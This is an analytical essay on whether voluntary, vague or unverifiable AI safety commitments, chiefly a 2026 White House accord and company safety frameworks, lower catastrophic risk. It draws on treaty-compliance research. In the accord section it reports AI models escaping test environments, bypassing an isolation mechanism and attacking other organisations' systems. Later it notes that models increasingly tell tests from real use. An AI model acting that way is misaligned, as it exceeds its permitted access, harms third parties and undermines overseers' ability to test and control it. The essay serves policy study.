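# Do Voluntary, Vague or Unverifiable AI Safety Commitments Reduce Catastrophic Risk?

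## The commitments in dispute and the three ways they can be weak

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company or a government to limit dangerous development or use of artificial intelligence. The largest AI developers have made many such promises since 2023, at the White House, at international summits and in policies on their own websites. Nearly all are voluntary, many are vaguely worded, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept them.

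People disagree about whether such promises make a catastrophe less likely or only make the public feel safer. In this debate, catastrophic risk means the probability of an outcome with mass casualties, comparable damage or a lasting loss of human control over AI. This definition is narrow, so a promise to label AI-generated pictures might do plenty of good without changing catastrophic risk.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

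On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short document at the White House. Some reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, because xAI is now part of it. Trump posted the text online as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The document is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the name Duball uses in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.

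The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out in most detail:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
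2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause about hacking follows several recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. In the best known, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the model behind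 that breach had bypassed one of OpenAI's internal mechanisms, which was meant to isolate it from the web. So the layers that check the controls matter at least as much as the controls themselves.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed the text. According to Semafor and Politico reporting collected in Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea and circulated the draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Meta was therefore both a signatory and the accord's main author. The two missing signatures are not evidence of indifference to safety. Two weeks later Microsoft's president was asking for stronger measures across the industry, as the title of Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And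 Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026) shows.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", a phrase quoted in the title of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), but the agreement is not legally binding. The text contains no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported, and no timeline. It also names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out.

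Trump defended self-policing by saying it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", because they are so complex. That may well be true, but the same difficulty would also make it hard for outsiders to find out whether the companies are policing themselves.

In December, after a meeting between the six companies and the administration's AI task force, the White House published the missing deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

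Sources differ on how firm the pledges are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing them. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, with no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company that hired an auditor on December 31 and received the first report in 2028 would still have done everything it promised to do by the deadline.

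### The case against it and the case for it

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Under the accord's four layers, the company designs the controls, staffs the team that tests them, and hires the auditor, whose findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Even an honest auditor might therefore answer only the questions the company chose to ask.

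Behind this lies a more general view, which Wheeler, in *The empty national AI policy framework*, had earlier compressed into five words: "Power does not regulate itself." It does not follow that companies should have no part in writing standards. When AI executives proposed a shared standards process to the G7 governments in the summer of 2026, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended taking the offer, on condition that governments and civil society join the process and that the results be enforceable. (Google and Meta, both signatories of the accord, are donors to the Brookings Institution, where these pieces appeared. If that pulls on the argument at all, it pulls the other way.)

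Congressman Ro Khanna proposed a smaller change. He welcomed the independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. This would keep the four layers and change only who receives the findings, which arguably matters most to people outside the company.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the document in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026). He describes it as charting a path toward a self-regulation standard and as a positive step in many ways, while granting that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. One can hold this view without believing that the one-page text makes anybody safer today, as long as it starts a process that produces better texts. Zuckerberg expressed the same view outside the White House ("this is a start"). The text gives it some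 support, since representatives of the companies are to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

The other argument for voluntary commitments is speed. When the Biden administration announced an earlier set in 2023, the Center for Data Innovation argued that governments and companies can create and refine such commitments much faster than laws, which matters a lot when the technology changes every few months.

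On enforcement, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that security laws would punish companies that neglect the problem. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage. This reply is weak for ordinary harms, because the prospect of paying damages later is a large part of what makes companies careful now. It is stronger for catastrophic risk. A company cannot pay for mass casualties if the damages exceed its total worth, and after a lasting loss of human control there may be no working court to sue in.

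The December deadlines give the "path" argument some support. A little over nine weeks after signing, the companies had gone from no dates to five commitments with dates, and a statute would hardly have moved that fast. But the deadlines don't address Wheeler's complaint, which was about how much a company must do. The minimum internal standards due in January are the first item that could address it, and the companies will write those themselves.

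A weak promise that is otherwise harmless can do harm by making a stronger measure less likely, an effect called displacement. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. The accord was certainly meant in part to reassure the public. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the meeting as aimed at Americans' fears about the technology, and in a Reuters/Ipsos survey published a week earlier, three-quarters of Americans said AI firms were not doing enough to prevent major damage. This doesn't prove displacement, which would require showing that Congress would otherwise have acted, and Congress was already at an impasse.

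### Vague, optional, uncheckable

The usual complaint about these commitments is that they are "toothless", a term that covers at least three defects. A commitment is weak if it has any of them.

A commitment is vague if two informed people could look at the same conduct and disagree about whether it broke the promise. A decent test is to try to write down, in advance, an observation that would count as a breach. This is easy for "hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026" but very hard for "robust internal controls", the phrase in the accord, because almost any company can call its controls robust until they fail.

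Optional membership means that a developer can stay out, or leave later, without breaking any rule. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the accord and don't have to explain why. Even a "morally binding" agreement might still carry a sanction, which is any penalty that somebody imposes for a broken promise, from a fine to exclusion from a group or a damaged reputation. But the accord has no sanction specified in advance.

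The remaining defect is poor verifiability. Verification is the gathering of evidence, by someone other than the promiser, on whether a promise was kept. One method is an external audit, in which an outside organisation examines a developer's claims and conduct. The detection probability matters most. This is the chance that someone discovers a broken promise in time for the discovery to make a difference. Even a thorough audit gives a poor detection probability if it would uncover a missing safeguard only a year after the model's release.

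A commitment can be voluntary, vague or unverifiable without being all three. Suppose a developer promises to stop training any model that scores above 60% on a named test of biological knowledge. The promise is precise, but it is voluntary, and if the developer runs the test in private, only its own staff will know the score. Now suppose a legislature makes the same rule compulsory for every developer but funds no inspectors. The rule is no longer voluntary, but it is just as hard to check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has this weakness, since it legally binds its members but has no inspection system. A company's promise to publish "a safety policy", by contrast, is easy for anyone to check online but vague, because almost any document would satisfy it.

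Voluntary, vague and unverifiable commitments need different remedies. Better drafting fixes vagueness but doesn't bind a rival who never signed. A law can bind that rival without giving inspectors the access they need to verify compliance. Critics who call a commitment toothless should therefore specify which weakness they mean.

The three weaknesses are not fully independent. Very vague wording undermines verification, since an inspector with access to every log file would still have to decide what counts as entering a system "in unintended ways". Checking a commitment therefore requires some precision, though precision is far from sufficient.

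Kal Raustiala, a scholar of international law, made a similar separation for treaties in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005). Raustiala distinguished an agreement's legal form (a binding contract or a pledge), its structure (the arrangements for monitoring and punishing violations) and its substance, which includes its depth, or how far it requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it. Raustiala argued that states often trade these off. A government that insists on a binding treaty may get it by accepting thinner content or weaker monitoring, so such a treaty may be less demanding or less closely monitored than people tend to assume. Form and structure correspond fairly well to optional membership and poor verifiability, but substance does not correspond to vagueness, because a precise promise can require nothing the parties would not have done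 anyway.

### Earlier and later promises

The 2026 accord had a precedent at the White House. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and eight more joined that September. They promised to red-team their models before release, which means having people inside and outside the company attack the models to find dangerous behaviour. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, report publicly on what their systems can do, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

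The most important gap in the commitments for catastrophic risk is between testing models and deciding whether to release them. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* observed that the commitments do not explain how red-teaming results will inform deployment decisions. They do not, for instance, require senior managers to see the results before deciding to release a model. A company could find something alarming in testing, release the model anyway, and still keep its promise. Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* welcomed the commitments but found them vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. The commitments were also meant to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, which could take a long time in the United States.

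The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, partly closed that gap. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models.

Most frameworks have an if-then structure. The company names a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A typical threshold is the ability to give real help to an amateur who wants to build a biological weapon. The company tests its models against the threshold as it develops them. If a model crosses it, the company must have the matching safeguards in place, such as filters against misuse or protection against theft of the model. A framework may also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop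 training or release until the safeguards are ready. In the Seoul text's version, companies commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

On paper, the pause commitment is the strongest of these promises because it obliges a company to give up something it badly wants. It also depends on every earlier step. The company chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results, so a generous reading at any step means the pause is never triggered. The Seoul text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also allows the companies' approaches to "evolve in the future", provided that they explain the changes publicly. That flexibility is sensible for a young science, but it also gives companies a way out of the pause.

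The Seoul signatories were a broad group by the standards of the field. They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* calls it good news that the French company Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu also signed.

In early December 2026, within ten weeks of the accord, several developers, this time including Microsoft, accepted another set of commitments, the Dumfries House Principles. The ten principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland and include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse notes that it is unclear whether they are binding.

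The ratings below concern the promises as written. How well companies have kept them is a separate matter.

| Promise | Wording | Membership | Checkable by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Vague; no timelines, no link from test results to release | Optional; fifteen companies by September 2023 | Partly: public reports yes, internal security no |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Mixed; a dated duty to publish, but each company sets its own thresholds | Optional; broad, with one Chinese developer | Partly: publication yes, test results mostly no |
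| Company safety frameworks | Mixed; some thresholds are fairly specific | Optional; the company can rewrite its own policy | Mostly no: the company tests and judges itself |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Vague | Optional; six US companies, without Microsoft and Amazon | Unclear: auditors report to the company's board |
| Its deadlines, December 2026 | Precise on dates, vague on content | Optional; the same six | Partly: hiring an auditor yes, quality of controls no |
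| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Very vague | Optional | No |

The membership column varies least, as expected in a list of voluntary promises. (Laws are different, and California passed one on audit standards in the same month as the accord.) The wording column varies more, and the wording has not improved steadily over time. The Seoul text of 2024, which includes thresholds and a clause on not deploying, is more specific about dangerous models than anything in the accord two years later. When outsiders can check something, it is nearly always whether a document exists or a company has appointed somebody. They can't check whether a safeguard would hold against a determined attacker.

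The table has no column for Raustiala's notion of depth, because depth cannot be judged from a commitment's text alone. Judging it requires knowing the difference between what a signatory did and what it would have done anyway. There is reason to suspect that this difference is small for the accord. Deutscher notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices in it, and NPR reports that some of the steps were things the companies were already doing in some form or had promised before. On 28 September, the day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". If the halt had come a week later, the accord would probably have been credited with it.

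## What it takes for a promise to lower the probability of catastrophe

Before crediting the accord for a halted release like OpenAI's, we have to answer three questions that people often confuse: whether the signatory kept its promise, whether the promise changed what the signatory did, and whether that change made a catastrophe less likely. A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the next, and a company can even break a promise and still behave better because it made one.

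*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) distinguishes obeying a rule from changing behavior because of it, using whaling and driving as examples. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so compliance was nearly perfect but the treaties had almost no effect on whaling. Even that compliance may have been overstated, since the Soviet Union falsified its catch data. Most drivers break speed limits, but they still drive more slowly than they would without them. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, the share of motorists above 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5% within months.

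Raustiala judges a rule only by the change in behaviour it causes, because many other things affect whether the underlying problem improves. For catastrophic risk, we also need to know whether that change makes a catastrophe less likely. A company might form a safety team only because it had agreed to in the accord. It would have kept its promise and changed its conduct, but the team might still never prevent anything.

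### A rough estimate

A simple calculation keeps the questions apart:

> reduction in risk = baseline risk × share of that risk that comes from signatories × rise in the probability that they use a safeguard × share of the risk that the safeguard removes − displacement

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the baseline risk of a catastrophe over ten years is 2%, and signatories account for 80% of it. The promise raises the probability that they use a certain safeguard from 60% to 75%, and the safeguard removes half of the risk wherever they use it. Then the promise lowers the risk by 2% × 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.12 percentage points, from 2% to 1.88%. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, even this small reduction would save 1,200 lives in expectation.

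The promise's effect on conduct is the 15-point rise, which can't be worked out from the 75% compliance rate alone. If every signatory keeps a promise to do what it would have done anyway, the rise and the benefit are both zero. A promise that signatories break half the time does much more good if only 10% would have used the safeguard without it, because the rise is then 40 points and the benefit is 0.32 percentage points.

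The gain shrinks if the promise displaces legislation. Suppose a law would remove 40% of the risk, and the promise makes legislators 5 percentage points less likely to pass it. The loss is 2% × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.04 percentage points, which leaves a net gain of 0.08. If the promise makes the law 15 points less likely to pass, the loss is 0.12, which cancels the gain.

The baseline risk doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies the gain and the loss alike. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% will disagree about how much the promise matters, but they can agree on whether it does net good. A lot of the argument about AI promises is about the baseline, which doesn't have to be settled to judge whether a promise helps.

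The estimate leaves out a good deal:

- It uses an average. If the companies that respond to a promise are the careful ones, which were never the main source of danger, the true benefit is smaller than the formula gives.
- It holds everyone else still, although rivals outside the agreement might copy the safeguard or might use the signatories' delay to get ahead.
- It treats the promise and the law as separate, when a law might have required the same safeguard. Displacement can also be negative, if a promise gives legislators a text to build on.
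- It fixes the safeguard's strength at one half, and a filter that stops half of today's attackers may stop fewer once models or attackers improve.

### Why high compliance can mean little

How much a promise increases safeguard use is hard to estimate because nobody observes what signatories would have done without the promise.

In the early 1990s several scholars of international agreements, among them Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes and Oran Young, reported that states generally keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement. They concluded that breaches mostly call for technical help and persuasion, since punishment is costly and rarely works. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high but rejected this conclusion. They gave the example of a school board member who has cut the budget for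 music. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts about the same number of mistakes in each, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But she never checked what the orchestras were playing, and those that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

States choose which treaties to join, so a compliance rate is informative only if we also know the treaties' depth, meaning how much they require states to change their behavior. Downs and colleagues found that many well-kept agreements had been shallow. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers at roughly the existing level, and its successor left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. The naval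 treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington in the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its members cheated on it a great deal.

The paper's game-theory model suggests why. Two countries that would otherwise charge tariffs of 100% can agree to lower them. Both gain if they comply, but each can gain more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from mutual compliance. A threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. Without any threat of retaliation, then, we should expect most agreements to be shallow and states to keep them.

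The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut conventional forces in Europe and strategic warheads are awkward cases for this view, because they were deep but made no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system collapsed around the same time, so nobody can say what it would have done without the treaties. This reply is fair but convenient, since a sceptic can nearly always imagine that a successful agreement was unnecessary. Their broader argument shows that we can't tell a useful promise from an empty one from a high compliance rate alone, but it doesn't show that shallow promises do nothing.

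Applied to AI, it predicts that companies will hire the auditors they promised, but will face strong pressure to break a pause commitment unless breaking it would harm them.

### Did IMF members change, or were the willing ones signing?

Political scientists have debated this problem using data from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A state that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promises not to restrict payments for imports, interest and other current transactions with foreigners. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent. The IMF offers no direct reward for it and rarely punishes a breach. The Dominican Republic restricted payments every year from 1967 to 1997, even though it was bound by the promise throughout.

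Article VIII is more comparable to AI promises than it looks, but only in part. It is fairly precise, and the IMF publishes data on each state's restrictions, so it lacks two of the three defects, vagueness and poor verifiability. It mainly tests whether an optional promise with almost no official sanction can change anything.

*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) argues that a public promise can change a government's behavior through reputation. Investors and traders prefer countries that keep their word, so a government that has publicly promised openness has more to lose by imposing restrictions. In the raw data, treaty signatories restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. Nobody in the dispute attributes the whole 50-point gap to the treaty. After controlling for economic conditions and other measured differences, Simmons estimated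 the effect at up to 27 percentage points.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, went back to the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members, and looked at what states did before they signed. About four years before signing, the share with restrictions began to fall sharply, from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually urged a member to accept Article VIII only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Comparing signatories with non-signatories is therefore like testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it, and then comparing the health of the two groups.

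Statistical controls can account only for measured differences between governments, and no database measures "political will". Von Stein therefore modelled the decision to sign together with the decision to restrict payments, and let the unmeasured causes of one correlate with those of the other. The estimated effect of the promise shrank to 13 points in a state's first year without restrictions and almost vanished after that. On this view, Article VIII mostly screened for governments that were going to avoid restrictions anyway.

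Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a promise can both screen and constrain governments. Only those that expect to comply will sign, and once they have signed, they may try harder to comply when times get bad. Simmons and Hopkins also showed that most of the gap between the two estimates came from other modelling choices, such as how to handle the time since a state's last restriction. They then matched states that signed with similar states that didn't, using membership of the world trade system and openness to capital flows as stand-ins for political will. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 43 points, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

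Simmons and Hopkins also disagreed with von Stein about how to treat states' good behaviour before signing. Simmons and Hopkins credit it to the treaty, because a state that reforms its policy in order to sign has changed its conduct because of the promise. This seems right in principle. But von Stein had noted that restrictions increased again after the year of signing, and that eventual signatories already differed from other states long before they signed. Neither finding fits well with the idea that governments were protecting their reputations. The IMF also generally wanted the restrictions removed before it let a member sign, whereas the White House and Seoul AI commitments set no conditions for companies to join.

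*Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018), a later reanalysis, gives the most believable estimate, mainly because it allows for unmeasured causes without the rigid assumptions that Simmons and Hopkins had criticised. It found that both sides were partly right. The promise made signatories about 6 points less likely to restrict payments, and the effect lasted roughly a decade. Non-signatories would have changed more, by about 10 points, if they had signed.

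| Estimate | How it deals with the counterfactual | Reduction in restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | It doesn't | 50 points |
| Simmons | Controls for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein | Also models unmeasured reasons for signing | 13 points in the first year without restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matches signatories with similar non-signatories | 24 points in the year after signing |
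| Braumoeller and colleagues | Models unmeasured reasons with looser assumptions | 6 points on average, for about a decade |

These figures shouldn't be used as forecasts for AI, but they do show how much the estimate depends on the method. With the raw gap of 50 points, the promise in the invented example above lowers catastrophic risk by 0.40 percentage points before accounting for displacement. With a gap of 6 points, it lowers the risk by only about 0.05 percentage points, and a 5-point fall in the chance of the law would cancel most of that gain.

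### What to measure when the outcome is too rare to count

The IMF researchers had a great advantage because payment restrictions are common. More than half of their 3,100 yearly observations included restrictions, whereas there have been no AI catastrophes to study so far.

Waiting for more data won't show whether the promise worked. In the invented example, a decade without a catastrophe is 98% likely without the promise and 98.12% likely with it, so a quiet decade is almost no evidence either way. A catastrophe wouldn't show that the promise had failed, since it was never supposed to bring the risk to zero. To detect the difference by counting catastrophes, with the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 200,000 independent worlds with the promise and 200,000 without it.

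The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. To the extent that there is a solution, it is to measure the steps by which a promise is supposed to lower the risk of catastrophe.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A safety framework should affect exactly this kind of decision, but it is harder to say whether the frameworks caused it, because a company might have done the same out of conscience or fear of lawsuits. It would help to know whether developers without a framework held back similar models, and what reasons managers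 gave at the time. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who score public evidence of compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, want companies to report what they did differently because of a commitment. Such reports would be self-serving, but outsiders could at least check the dates.

Testers can estimate how much risk a safeguard removes by attacking a model with and without it. These tests are getting less reliable because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Near misses, such as models getting out of test environments, happen often enough to be counted, but nobody knows how many of them correspond to one catastrophe. The count can also mislead, because a company that starts disclosing its incidents will appear to have more of them even if its conduct is improving.

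Cases where keeping a promise hurts the company's business are the most informative about whether the promise changed its behavior. A delay to a model nobody was waiting for is very weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if a company delays a model because a safeguard isn't ready while a rival is about to release something similar, especially if the company's own managers had wanted to go ahead.

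## Vague wording: what it leaves undecided and why some defend it

Keeping a promise can hurt a company's business only if somebody can tell when the promise applies. If the wording is loose enough, managers who want to release a model can read the promise as allowing it, so they never have to choose between keeping the promise and releasing the model.

Google DeepMind's safety framework contains a good example of vague wording. The company relies on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. In version 2.0, it wrote that red-teaming and new threat models "will" lead to updates of the safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares this with version 3.0, in which safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

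It is hard to think of anything Google DeepMind could do that would break the newer promise. A person, not monitoring, must judge whether an update is necessary, but the promise doesn't name that person, define "necessary" or set a deadline. The word "may" also lets the company leave a safety case unchanged even after finding that it needs an update.

For a breach to be possible, the wording has to settle who judges, by what measure, by when, and what happens next. Here is a version that does, with invented numbers:

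> Every month, Google DeepMind will test whether attackers can get past the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. If more than 1% of attempts succeed, the AGI Safety Council will publish a revised safety case within 30 days. If the council misses that deadline, the company will withdraw the model from public use on day 31.

Anyone with the test results and the relevant dates could now recognise a breach. The council is a real body that version 2.0 named along with two others. Version 3.0 replaced all three with an "appropriate governance function".

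Changing "may" to "will" strengthens a commitment less than one might expect, because the company can still decide what the commitment requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". This sounds much stricter than Google DeepMind's sentence, but Anthropic's own executives would have decided which levels were acceptable. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it deems a pause appropriate, which is a permission the company cannot violate because it requires nothing.

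The rewritten sentence also has problems. The company could make its monthly attacks weaker, 1% might be far too many, and a model that helps with cyberattacks would still be allowed. Some people defend looser wording because of problems like these.

### What twelve frameworks leave open

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion and supported each score with quotations and reasons. A company that wrote "we may consider" scored lower than one that wrote "we will".

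Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a lot of the missing content already exists in some company's framework.

Some of the criteria correspond closely to what a breakable promise has to settle:

| What the wording must settle | How the twelve frameworks scored |
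|---|---|
| Who judges | Ten got 50% or more for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model |
| By what measure | Eight got 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds; nobody got more than 10% for numerical targets for safeguards against misuse |
| By when | Seven got 10% or less for saying how often they will test |
| What happens next | Four got 50% for a policy of halting development if safeguards fall short; the other eight got 25% or less |

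So the companies are fairly clear about who decides (usually their own executives) and much less clear about what the decision depends on.

All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Some give figures for how bad an outcome has to be, but set no limit on its probability. xAI's mentions more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's mentions thousands of people dead or gravely injured. One company could estimate the chance of such an outcome at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 20, and both could call the risk acceptable. Stelling and colleagues would prefer something like "less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage".

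More precise wording is clearly possible in places. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is met when a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. People could still argue about what counts as a generation, but that leaves much less room for dispute than "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the extra help a model gives an attacker.

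The study concludes that the frameworks are better suited to helping a company learn than to helping outsiders hold it accountable. Engineers can work quite well with "as appropriate", since they can ask a colleague what it means and revise the answer as they learn more. But a regulator reading the same phrase can't predict what the company will do or tell afterwards whether it complied. This matters more now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer noncommittal words like "may".

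These scores measure companies' documents, not their conduct, so a careful company with a terse document scores lower than a careless one with an eloquent document. The criteria also give credit for having a threshold, even one set far too high. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The 54% figure also needs some caution, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best score belonged to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading developers. That might mean the leaders could easily do better, or that promises about very dangerous models are easy to make for companies that are nowhere near building one.

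The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) later found much the same weakness, with thresholds still rarely quantitative. Its panel of seven experts, using evidence up to June 2026, gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C. The panel did its own scoring, but this is not fully independent confirmation because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The institute also examined recent statements in which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Neither company had defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

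### The case for loose wording

Legal scholars know this problem as the choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, fixes its content in advance. A standard, such as Montana's duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves much of the content to whoever judges the conduct later. In the best-known economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Harvard economist and law professor Louis Kaplow argued that rules take more effort to write because somebody has to work out the right answer beforehand, while standards take more effort to use because everyone who follows or applies them has to work it out again. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often and in much the same form, and standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

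Releases of frontier models are rare and varied. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good numerical threshold takes 2,000 hours of expert work to write and 50 hours to apply to each model, whereas a standard such as "acceptable risk" takes 100 hours to write and 300 to apply. The threshold takes less total work only from the eighth model onwards. If its tests go out of date after four models, a company working alone should stick with the standard. But twelve developers releasing four models each could apply a shared threshold 48 times, with less than a third of the work the standard would take. Kaplow's argument is therefore a better reason for companies to write rules together than to have no rules.

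It also assumes an independent judge. Courts decide what counts as "reasonable" driving, and their decisions guide later drivers. A company that applies "acceptable" to its own model writes the standard, is bound by it and decides whether it has been met. A vague standard could still work if somebody independent applied it before release, but few frameworks provide for that.

Another argument for loose wording is that nobody knows what future models will be like. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces, but by early 2026 they could run code, use computers and carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined the safeguards for nearby levels of capability in detail and deliberately left those for later levels largely undefined. This seems sensible, because a precise rule from 2023 about what a chatbot may say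 would not have covered an agent that breaks into other people's servers.

A precise rule can also direct effort towards the wrong target. If a company has to keep successful attacks below 1% on a particular test, its engineers have an incentive to train the filters against that test. The score would improve, but the filters might be no better at stopping a patient attacker who uses a different method.

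Precise triggers also give a company an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, if doing so would require expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, include this problem among the company's reasons for loosening its policy. The incentive is real, but a company can act on it only when the threshold leaves it room for judgement. A sharper threshold applied by somebody else would reduce the problem.

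### When the biological thresholds became hard to read

The best evidence for defenders of vague wording comes from Anthropic's experience with biology. Anthropic set capability thresholds in advance and expected that crossing one would be a clear event it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. But it reports that the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had anticipated.

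Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, since answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than growing one. To find out more, Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory. The results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.
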